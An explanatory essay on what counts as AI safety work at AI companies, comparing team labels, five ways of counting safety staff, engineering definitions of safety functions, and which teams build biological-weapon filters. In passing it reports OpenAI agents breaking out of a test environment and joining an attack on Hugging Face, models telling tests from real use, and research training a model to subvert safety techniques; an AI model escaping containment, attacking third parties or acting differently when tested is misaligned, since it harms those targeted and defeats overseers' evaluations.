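# What counts as a safety function in AI companies, and why team names mislead

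## The names companies give to safety work

*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), an article in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, calls the group of roughly 90 people a "responsibility team" in its opening sentence.

Companies that build advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), employ people to keep those systems from causing harm. These people work in teams with names such as Alignment, Safeguards, Preparedness, Responsibility, Security, and Trust and Safety. Each company picks its own names, and no outside body decides what a team must do to call itself a safety team. Journalists, regulators and researchers want to know how many people at a company work on safety, but the answer depends on which of these teams they count.

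### What people do under each name

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. According to Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, the researcher writes code, runs machine-learning experiments and contributes to papers. In one sample project, staff train a language model to subvert the company's own safety techniques and then measure how well it succeeds. The work is meant to protect more or less everyone from a future system that acts against its makers' wishes. Axios, in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), instead defined alignment as making AI programs share the goals of the people who use them. The two definitions conflict when a user wants help with a crime, and several of the jobs below exist because some users want such help.

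Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings. A trained model is a large collection of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and interpretability researchers try to work out what procedures those numbers implement, in both small toy models and full-sized ones. One obstacle is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units, so a single unit rarely has one clear meaning. According to Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, the company treats interpretability as safety work because it believes that understanding how models work is the most robust way to make advanced systems safe. The safety benefit is indirect and depends on that belief being correct. The team also has a joint project with Pretraining, the group that runs the first and largest stage of a model's training. A reader who doubts Anthropic's belief could reasonably classify the job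 as basic science.

Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help a malicious person cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testers write questions and tasks that a weapon-maker or hacker would need help with, run the model on them, compare the results with what a person could do without it, and report whether the model has crossed a threshold the company set in advance. OpenAI has called this work Preparedness. At Google, some of it fell to the responsibility team in the DIGITIMES headline. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, lists tests for nuclear, biological and chemical risks among the team's duties.

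Test results can change what a company releases. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. This weakens the evidence from any test, and evaluators now face a problem that alignment researchers also study.

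Safeguards are the technical and operational measures that stop people from misusing a released model. An engineer on Anthropic's Safeguards team builds systems that detect unwanted behaviour, sometimes act on it automatically, and pass cases to analysts for review. The engineer also reports patterns of abuse to researchers, who use them in training to make models harder to misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (Claude is the company's AI model) lists specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science and threat intelligence on the team, as well as engineers. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, including analysts for chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. The work protects the public from harm by the company's own customers, ranging from fraud to mass killing.

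Trust and safety means writing and enforcing rules on what users may do, to protect users and bystanders from other users. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older page, describes a routine that a social network moderator would recognize. Software tracks which users and customers break the rules and triggers an automatic action or a review when they pass a threshold, and staff decide the doubtful cases. One job at Anthropic deals with human trafficking, sextortion, image-based sexual abuse, bullying and harassment. Anthropic calls it Safeguards Analyst, but a social network would probably advertise it as a trust and safety job.

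Security staff protect the company's models, data and systems from theft and intrusion. They control who can reach a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which amount to the model itself), watch the network for intruders and repair weak points in the software. This work mainly benefits the company, but it also protects the public, because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. Security teams may also have to contain the company's own AI systems. In July 2026, some OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a closed test environment, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the technology company Hugging Face, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's account of OpenAI's technical report. Confining such agents takes a security team's methods, but it addresses a problem that alignment researchers worry about.

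Responsible AI covers fairness, privacy, social effects and the ethical review of products. Someone in this field might measure whether a speech product makes more errors for one dialect than another, or review a colleague's launch plan. Google's responsibility team also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council of senior staff that evaluates the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations. This work protects users, and social groups that a product may treat unfairly, from harm that can occur without an attacker, even when the product works as its makers built it.

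Safety policy, in the narrow sense, means writing rules for the company itself. The staff draft and revise the frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which protections, and negotiate its wording with engineers and executives. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. This work protects the public from reckless decisions to build or release a model, to the extent that the company follows its own rules. The same companies also use "policy" in other senses. On Anthropic's Safeguards team it usually means rules for users. In Google's job listing *Executive Policy Engagement Lead, DeepMind* (2026) it means government affairs, and applicants need ten years' experience in public policy, government affairs or executive engagement.

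### Where the names came from

The term "trust and safety" came from online marketplaces and social networks, which needed people to deal with fraud, harassment and illegal material. AI companies adopted the name and the methods when they opened their own products to the public. The term "security" is older and comes from information security, the practice of defending computers and data against attackers.

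Responsible AI grew out of corporate ethics programmes. Google's Responsible Innovation team, its main internal watchdog on AI ethics, sat in the office of compliance and integrity, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, an OODA Loop news brief from early 2024. That office was part of the global affairs division, where the responsibility team moved, according to the DIGITIMES article.

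The word "alignment" came from researchers, many of them outside the companies at first, who worried about AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which lasted from 2023 to May 2024, was named for this concern. Axios described superalignment as making sure the most advanced systems do not turn on their creators.

People from each tradition expect harm from a different source: trust and safety staff from abusive users, security staff from intruders, responsible AI staff from the company's own carelessness, and alignment researchers from the model. The names therefore reflect people's professional backgrounds more than the harm they prevent, and people from two backgrounds can end up working on the same problem. Anthropic announced its Safeguards Research Team on its Alignment Science team's blog, and the new team's remit includes monitoring for both misuse by users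 and misalignment in the model. The Alignment Science advertisement also lists safeguards research among its topics. Another topic is "model welfare", the question of whether an AI system might have interests of its own that deserve consideration, and that work is meant to protect the model.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

English has separate words for safety and security, while many languages use one word for both. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a commentary by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, draws the usual distinction. Safety means preventing harm in general, as in aviation or nuclear engineering, while security implies an adversary, as at an airport.

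A change of name prompted that commentary. On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute. According to its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a team on criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same release Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

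If both men were right, the government had changed little beyond the name. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, disagreed. The Independent, in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, reported his objection that the government was cutting bias out of the institute's scope altogether and might leave unaddressed a range of harms it had earlier promised to tackle there. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) answered in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. The disagreement is partly about what the institute did before 2025 and partly about whether bias counts as a safety issue, and a new name cannot settle either question. In the letter, Kyle also warned that risks may come from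 the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so the word "security" now covered the alignment researchers' concern too.

A name can also stay the same while the work it covers shrinks. Bengio and colleagues kept "safety" in the title of their 2026 report but dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They wanted to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and to complement other bodies that address the broader questions, such as a scientific panel at the United Nations. Going by these reports, a privacy specialist's work would count as safety work under the 2025 edition but probably not under the 2026 one.

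Chinese uses the same word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. Its drafters used the phrase "basic security requirements" in its English title. Translators for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote "safety" instead because they judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse.

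Neither English word fully describes what the standard covers. Companies must reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of it is "illegal and unhealthy" information. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed types of risk. The rules on training data also cover intellectual property and personal information, and the rules on model training cover regular security audits of code and checks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. The standard also sets rules for safety data annotation, in which workers label examples that developers use to make a model's answers safer. In the standard's terms, these annotators do *anquan* work, though English-speaking readers might not think of them as safety staff.

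The same ambiguity affects what companies promise. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* and released it in Chinese and English. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project, in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), cites the pledge as an example of an imagined convergence between the two sides and urges caution. A shared English word is weak evidence of a shared concern. To establish that the concern is shared, one would have to look at what the signatories' staff test for.

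### Label, team and task

Everyday talk about "the safety team" mixes up labels, teams and tasks, which need separate words. A label is the name a company gives a team, such as Safeguards or Responsibility. A team is a group of people with a manager and a place in the organisation. A task is work people do, whatever their team is called. A safety function is one or more tasks that people carry out to prevent or limit harm from AI systems.

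Labels and tasks can change independently. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), which was on a job site in June 2026, has a shorter title than the Alignment Science advertisement but the same opening description, so the label changed while the task, judging by that wording, did not. Google kept a label but widened its task in April 2024, when *Building for our AI future* announced that the company had moved some of its responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety team, where it was investing more in testing AI models. The Trust and Safety label, which began with the policing of users, now covered evaluation as well. Safety work can also have no safety label, as when an engineer in a product group spends a month building a filter for harmful output.

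Outsiders also apply their own labels to teams. More than two years before the DIGITIMES headline, UKTN's *Google to merge Responsible AI with DeepMind team* (2024) called Google's Responsible AI team "its AI safety team". Google DeepMind also has a team with "safety" in its name, judging by a speaker's title on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, *AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) A reader who sees "Google's safety team" in the press therefore can't tell which group the reporter meant.

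Measuring safety effort by team names can inflate the total by counting work that most readers would not call safety, or deflate it by leaving out work that they would. What most readers think is an imprecise standard, and reasonable readers disagree about some jobs. For example, Anthropic has advertised for a Safeguards Enforcement Lead to act against people who breach its terms by using its models to train competing AI systems. The company describes this use as a category of harm. A sceptic would reply that the job protects Anthropic's business, and a defender that a copied model may reach the public without the original's protections. Anyone who measures safety effort by the headcount of the Safeguards team has accepted the defender's view, perhaps without noticing.

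It is easier to undercount safety staff by accident than to overcount them. A count limited to teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their names would miss Google's responsibility team, including the people who tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. Counting all 90 people on the team would include those who studied the psychological effects of chatbots, which is a safety function under some of the rival definitions but not others. Google's total would be higher than 90 under any broad definition. In its statement on the move, the company told the Wall Street Journal that "many teams across Google work on AI safety and responsibility", but gave no number for them.

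## Five definitions of a safety function and what each one counts

To count its safety staff, Google would first have to decide who qualifies, and researchers have not agreed on how to decide. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, doubts that the field can make swift progress without a shared understanding of what safe use of AI means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, see no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field. Both papers are about research, but counting staff raises the same problem more awkwardly, because each employee must be either counted or left out.

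The five main definitions identify a safety function by its team's label, the harm its work addresses, the company's purpose in paying for that work, the work's effect on risk, or the authority of the people who do it.

### An invented company

The table describes a hypothetical company with 5,000 staff. The last two columns are cumulative, adding one group at a time down the list.

| Group | People | Running total | Share of 5,000 |
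|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 60 | 60 | 1.2% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 40 | 100 | 2.0% |
| Safeguards engineers | 100 | 200 | 4.0% |
| Trust and safety | 250 | 450 | 9.0% |
| Security | 150 | 600 | 12.0% |
| Responsible AI | 40 | 640 | 12.8% |
| A team called Safety Policy | 60 | 700 | 14.0% |
| Model trainers, 300 people at a fifth of their time | 60 FTE | 760 | 15.2% |

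A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time. The 300 trainers spend a fifth of their hours on the model's behaviour, such as what it refuses to do, which makes 60 FTE.

The count grows almost thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom, though everyone's job stays the same. The order of the rows is also a choice. Someone most concerned with fraud would start with trust and safety and count 250 people in the first row.

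### Counting by label

The simplest method is to pick a word and count every team that has it in its name. Two people who use the same organisation chart will get the same answer, and the company has little reason to object because it chose the names. An outsider with a leaked chart and no contacts inside the company may have no other option.

In the invented company, only Trust and Safety and Safety Policy have "safety" in their names. Counting by that word gives 310 people, or 6.2 percent, and misses every alignment researcher and everyone who tests the models for dangerous capabilities. Including teams with "safeguards" in their names raises the total to 410, but still leaves out all the alignment researchers. The company could also add 150 people to the count by renaming its security team Safety and Security.

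Label counts are easy to repeat and distort. They are most useful for tracking one company over a period when it did not reorganise.

### Counting by the harm addressed

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a wide definition, which they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Any kind of harm counts, so work on biased outputs qualifies along with work on bioterrorism. Applied to staff, the definition would include every row of the table, a total of 760 people.

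Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition excludes most work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, work on justice for people whom a system has already harmed, and projects that use AI to improve people's lives. A lawyer who arranges compensation for the victims of a faulty system would probably not count, though one who rewrites the rules to prevent a repeat would.

The rival view restricts safety to preventing catastrophic harm, usually from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call it the Catastrophic Conception. They find it in the writing of many people in the field, including some who would endorse the wide definition if asked. *Alignment and Safety, part one*, a LessWrong essay, also describes "AI safety" as current shorthand for work on existential risk, though the phrase covers more than that.

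The argument for the narrow view is that catastrophes are worse than everyday abuse and more neglected. A company can refund a fraud victim, but nobody can reverse an engineered pandemic. Customers and the press also push companies much harder to deal with everyday abuse than to prevent disasters that have not happened yet. A headcount that combines the two will mostly count people doing everyday work. In the invented company, trust and safety has 250 people, while alignment, interpretability and evaluation have 100 between them. Readers can learn very little from the figure of 760 about how many people are trying to prevent a catastrophe.

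Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against the narrow view on several grounds. Much of the field's central technical work consists of experiments on existing models and is not tied to any one size of harm. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text they learned from. Under the narrow view, if two papers reported similar experiments, only the one that mentioned future systems would count as safety research. The view may even help a company talk about distant dangers while resisting rules on present ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI laboratories should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

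These arguments are stronger for funding research than for counting staff. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent. Weak projects would rank below strong ones, so a wide field has little downside. A headcount gives every employee equal weight. If the invented company hired 250 more moderators and dismissed half of its alignment and interpretability researchers, its total under the wide definition would rise from 760 to 980.

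The narrow count is hard to make in practice because several teams deal with both kinds of harm. Alignment, interpretability and evaluation come to 100 people, or 2 percent. Adding all the safeguards engineers and security staff would bring the total to 350, or 7 percent, but only some of their work concerns weapons or the theft of a model. The company itself may not know the split, since one engineer can maintain the filters for both explosives and scams.

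Published research gives some support to the wide view. A study of AI safety papers, described in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, found that a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction and that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested ways to reduce a risk. However, the study included established safety-engineering outlets, where one would expect little talk of extinction, and a paper can help prevent a catastrophe without using the word. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace how the meaning of safety has widened to include matters such as mental wellbeing. They find benefits and costs in the change and decline to say whether it is progress.

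### Counting by purpose

A definition based on purpose counts only the work a company wouldn't do if it cared only about its products. This excludes security staff, because any firm with valuable secrets hires them. It also excludes work on fraud and harassment, which any service open to the public has to deal with, and filters, which business customers expect. The remaining work shows what the company gives up for safety, which is often what people want to know when they ask whether a company takes safety seriously.

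On that reasoning, the count excludes the invented company's security, trust and safety, and safeguards staff, along with its model trainers. It includes the 200 people, or 4 percent, who work on alignment and interpretability, evaluation, responsible AI, and safety policy. Each of these decisions is open to challenge. For example, alignment research may also make a model easier to sell, and a company may write a safety policy mainly to satisfy legislators.

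This method leaves out work that protects the public but also serves the company's commercial interest. A carmaker with no interest in anyone's welfare would still fit brakes, because nobody would buy a car without them, and the brakes would still prevent deaths. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent protects the public even if it exists partly because a scandal would drive customers away. The 4 percent is therefore a rough measure of the company's commitment beyond its commercial interest, but a poor guide to how much protection the public gets. Outsiders also cannot observe what a company would have done with different motives, and companies have an incentive to describe their motives generously.

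European law uses a weaker test of purpose. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amended Act treats an AI system as serving a safety function when one of its intended purposes is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. Brakes would pass this test, because something can have both a safety purpose and a commercial one. The European Parliament's summary describes the change as a restriction to AI systems likely to harm the health and safety of people or property, which is closer to a test of effect. Both versions apply to parts of products, so a regulator could not use either to count a company's staff.

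### Counting by effect

A company might sincerely aim for safety and achieve none, or make its models safer only as a side effect of making them better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, therefore look for "differential safety progress", technical improvements that raise a system's safety disproportionately to its other qualities. They compare AI with ordinary computing, where people can usually tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as entangled as ability and safety are in AI, a chip designer could present a faster processor as security research. They call it safetywashing when improvements in AI ability are presented as safety research in this way.

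This definition comes closest to what the public cares about, whether the danger goes down. It also guards against a company counting the whole project of training a larger model as safety work because the model makes fewer mistakes. Ren and colleagues point out that a more capable system has fewer random accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it.

The 40 evaluators in the invented company are hard to classify under this definition. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon improves safety only if somebody acts on the result, by adding a safeguard or delaying the release. Strictly applied, the definition would leave out the evaluators in any year when the company ignored their results, even if they did the same work as the year before. It would also leave out researchers who spent two years on a promising method that failed, and count a project that turned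 out useful by luck.

Counting by effect can even make safety researchers count against the total. Interpretability staff who work with a pretraining group, as some at Anthropic do, might learn something that makes the next model more capable. Someone would then have to weigh the safety insight against the gain in ability, and there is no agreed unit for either. Ren and colleagues propose testing for the difference instead of arguing about it, but many of the available safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) largely track general ability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. Counting by effect therefore gives no number for the invented company without a study of each project, in some cases years after the work ended.

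### Counting by authority

Counting by authority includes only the people who can delay or stop a release, because a team that finds a danger but lacks that power can only give advice. If the invented company has promised not to release a model until its evaluators sign off, and no one else can delay or stop a release, the count is 40 people, or 0.8 percent, the lowest of any definition here.

Defining a safety function by its authority over releases is attractive because authority is hard to fake. A company that lets its evaluators postpone or veto a product launch gives up much more than one that only hires more researchers. A large safety staff without that authority may do excellent work that the company overrides whenever a competitor is about to launch.

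People who don't work on safety can also have the power to stop a release. The chief executive has it, and the finance director, the lawyers and an engineer who expects the servers to crash may have it too. Anyone counting safety functions this way has to add "on safety grounds", which brings back the question of which harms qualify. The definition also leaves out people who improve safety but have no say over releases, such as a researcher who invents a better way to detect when a model is lying.

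A veto over releases also does not prevent harm that happens before a release. It would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were in a test environment. Companies' published rules show who formally holds the veto, but those may not be the people who dare to use it in the week of a launch.

### What engineers mean by a safety function

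Engineers use the term more exactly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic systems that keep machines and industrial plants safe. The IEC's introduction to it, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. An analysis of the hazard might show that a brake must act before anyone has lifted the cover more than 5 millimetres, and must stop the blade within one second. Those requirements describe the safety function. A separate assessment of how badly and how often people could get hurt determines how reliably it has to work.

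An overview by IEC (2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel that might burst. A valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and should reduce the risk by a factor of 150. Engineers sort such requirements into four safety integrity levels, from level 1, which reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, to level 4, which reduces it by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. If a hazard would otherwise kill someone about once in ten years, a safety function with a factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years.

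In the engineering sense, a safety function is something a system does about one specified hazard, with a stated reliability, so a department never counts as one. The closest equivalent at an AI company is an automatic filter that reads each request and blocks those seeking help with, say, a nerve agent. To meet the engineering standard, the company would have to name the hazard, specify what the filter must do and state how often it may fail.

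Much valuable safety work falls outside the term "functional safety". IEC's introduction uses the example of protecting an electric motor from overheating. A sensor that cuts the power before the motor gets too hot is functional safety, because it depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety. Developers who remove weapons recipes from a model's training data are doing something like adding insulation. IEC's introduction describes inherent safety through design as "of primary importance", so IEC does not rank such work lower.

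A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify. It responds to its inputs, and IEC allows a machine's ordinary control system to carry out safety functions. But the engineering concept requires a figure for how often the function will fail, and a developer can rarely state in advance how often refusals will fail against a determined user.

The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. An AI company's filter fits this definition because the risk rises as soon as it breaks, whereas an interpretability team could take a month off without making the released model more dangerous. The definition would therefore exclude nearly all research, which may protect the public later but does not protect it now.

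Engineers also disagree about whether a person can be part of a safety function, which matters for trust and safety staff who review doubtful cases. The British oil refining industry's association had drawn up conditions under which a human operator could count as part of one in systems that stop fuel tanks from overflowing. Derbyshire (2023) rejects this in *The Use of an Operator as a SIL 1 component*, a consultant's presentation. He argues that IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, requires an automatic chain of sensor, logic and final action, and that a person who decides how to answer an alarm belongs to the "other means" of reducing risk. But his slides reproduce a note in the standard on how to allow for an operator's reliability when human action is part of the system. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an article on a trade website, quotes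 companion guidance that treats a worker's press of a shutdown button as part of the function in some cases. Derbyshire's conclusion looks too strong as a reading of the text, though his worry that companies will rely on tired operators instead of building automatic protection is reasonable.

For the invented company, the engineering definition counts at most the 100 safeguards engineers who build and run automatic controls, or 2 percent. Adding the trust and safety staff as human operators would give 350, or 7 percent. Both numbers are probably too high, because IEC's introduction defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to people's health, which would exclude a filter against investment scams. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure from governments and researchers to extend the definition of safety for AI beyond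 physical harm, since AI systems can also reinforce systemic harms.

### The test case: training on human feedback

The last row of the table, the model trainers, is the hardest to classify. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers collect judgements from people, or from another model, about which of several answers is best. They then train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training teaches a model to follow instructions, be polite and decline some requests, which makes it both safer and much easier to sell.

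Harding and Kirk-Giannini list this training among research on preventing harm from current systems. One reason to agree is that people can often recognise a good answer to a complex question more easily than they can write one, so they can supervise a model by judging its answers on tasks they could not do themselves. Ren and colleagues collect further arguments for this view, though they regard all of them as unreliable. One is that a system that does exactly what it was told can be disastrous when the instruction leaves out something people care about. Another is that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations when its goals do not, making it competent at the wrong thing. Ability and the capacity to take direction would then be separate properties, and training on feedback is an attempt to improve the second.

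One argument against counting preference training as safety work is that people prefer clever assistants, so training a model towards their preferences partly trains it to be more capable. The preferences often concern writing code, summarising documents and editing copy, and Ren and colleagues record the objection that this amounts to "business alignment". Some preferences are also bad guides to welfare, because people choose things they regret the next day and some want to hurt others.

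Ren and colleagues then checked how far the standard tests of human preference differ from tests of ability. They scored 26 chat models on ability, using a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings from two preference tests. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two anonymous models' answers. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions by criteria meant to match human taste. The correlation with ability was 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena and 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, where 100 percent would mean identical rankings. Different tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the preference tests were much like two more tests of ability. Some of the best models without chat training also scored higher than many chat models on MT-Bench.

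This is good evidence that a high preference score doesn't show that a company has made progress on safety. It is weaker evidence about training on feedback, because the study compared different models, not the same model before and after that training. Both tests also mostly reward helpful answers, and neither was designed to measure whether a model refuses a request for a bomb recipe. Ren and colleagues accept that if dangerous edge cases persist as models improve, the current preference tests fail to capture them.

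It makes sense to divide the task. Teaching a model to write better summaries is product work under every definition except perhaps a very loose reading of "all harm". Teaching it to refuse help with weapons prevents harm, and might pass the test of effect if it does not also make the model more capable. It might also pass the test of purpose, since refusals annoy some paying customers. Neither task gives the trainers any authority over a release, and a count by label would include neither if their team is called Post-Training.

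The table makes part of this division by counting only a fifth of the trainers' time. But that fifth is time spent on "model behaviour", which covers tone and helpfulness as well as refusals. If half of it goes on refusals and similar work, the last row should be 30 FTE instead of 60. The company could measure the split by asking the trainers to keep time sheets for a month, but an outsider has no way to do so.

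### The total to divide by

Companies and their critics can also choose the denominator. The 60 people in alignment and interpretability are 1.2 percent of the invented company's 5,000 staff, but if 1,500 of the staff are technical, they are 4 percent of technical staff. Counting by purpose also gave 4 percent, but that was a share of all staff, and the group was more than three times as large.

Either total is valid, but the people counted have to belong to it. Dividing all 760 by the 1,500 technical staff would give a meaningless 51 percent, because many of the moderators and policy writers are not among the 1,500. Counting heads instead of full-time equivalents can also mislead. Counting each of the 300 model trainers as a whole person brings the total to 1,000 people, or 20 percent of the company, and a press officer could truthfully announce that a thousand employees work on safety.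 A rival with the same staff could report 1.2 percent, and a reader comparing the two figures would conclude that one company cared far more about safety than the other.

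## The same label at different companies

Unlike the invented company, real companies don't give each kind of work its own team, and they draw the boundaries between teams in different places. The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute also surveyed the companies, asking among other things for the name, scope and size of any team doing mainly technical safety research. Companies had to separate immediate product safety, such as filters and defences against jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules), from longer-range research.

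Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered in that form. OpenAI named two senior staff and eight subteams or projects. Anthropic listed four research areas with links and added "and more". Meta named two teams. The index includes no answer from Google DeepMind to this question, and xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey.

### Which team does which task

The table combines the survey answers with companies' job listings and published documents. The Google column also draws on press reports about the responsibility team. "Not stated" means that none of these sources names a team for the task, though someone may still be doing it. Microsoft has no column because the index does not cover it.

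| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Alibaba | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Alignment Science | Alignment; Safety Systems | AGI Safety and Alignment | Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Interpretability | Interpretability | Mechanistic Interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability team | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
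| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Safeguards | Preparedness | Responsibility team | Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Filters against misuse | Safeguards | Preparedness | not stated | not stated | not stated | Qwen Team | Safety Center |
| Enforcing rules on users | Safeguards | not stated | Trust and Safety | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
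| Privacy research | Safeguards | Safety Systems | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Security | Security | not stated | not stated | AI Security | not stated | Security team | not stated |

Meta's cells are less certain than some others because they are based on team names, as its survey answer didn't describe what the teams do. Anthropic's answer also listed a "frontier red team" without describing it. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, so that team may well share the evaluation work with Safeguards.

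OpenAI's job listings describe its Preparedness team in different ways. *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, on OpenAI's careers site in August 2026, describes the team as keeping misuse safeguards, misalignment safeguards, alignment tools and security measures up to date. *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, from about a month earlier, has nearly the same paragraph but leaves out misalignment safeguards. *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, about AI systems that help to build better AI systems, includes misalignment safeguards but leaves out misuse safeguards and security, and the sentence is missing a few words. Someone apparently adapted a stock paragraph for each job, so an outsider who read only one listing would get the team's remit slightly wrong.

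Companies write job listings to attract applicants, so the listings emphasize a team's ambitions and rarely mention its size or whether it can delay a release. Copies of old listings can also stay online. Anthropic's listing for an *Applied Safety Research Engineer, Safeguards*, a job designing methods for safety evaluations, stayed on an investor's job board after applications had closed.

The department at the top of a job listing can also mislead. OpenAI listed *Data Scientist, Preparedness* under Data Science, although the job description places the Preparedness team in Safety Systems. Anthropic listed *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* under Technical Program Management. The job involves making sure safeguards are in place when a new model launches, but a search of Anthropic's safety departments would not find it.

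### Who builds the filter against biological weapons

Companies often describe their defences against biological weapons, so this work is a good example to compare across companies. One such defence is a filter that scans conversations as they happen and intervenes if a user seems to be getting help with a weapon. Someone has to work out what an attacker would ask, test whether the model could answer, build and run the filter, and deal with the people it catches.

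At Anthropic, nearly all of this work is labeled Safeguards. Anthropic calls its filters classifiers, and most are versions of Claude that staff have instructed or trained to detect one type of violation. When a classifier flags a request, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Staff can then warn the user or close the account. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (short chunks of text) without using too much computing power or blocking harmless requests, even though a biology student's homework can look a lot like the start of a dangerous conversation.

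The biological filter is part of a stricter set of protections that Anthropic activated for Claude 4 Opus under its frontier safety framework. According to a hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the Safeguards team builds the classifiers and probes that run over every conversation with Opus. Probes are small detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. Another group, described in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, prototypes new protections and tests them on past data and a portion of live traffic before they are added to the product.

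OpenAI's equivalent is mostly called Preparedness. The threat modeler works out how people could misuse a model in biology, cyberattacks and other areas, then estimates with the company's "Bio and Cyber Leads" how much risk remains after the planned safeguards. The researcher on frontier risk mitigations develops new protections with specialists in biology and other fields. It is unclear from the listings who runs the finished filter from day to day. It may be another part of Safety Systems, which also hires engineers through OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI Safety* (2026).

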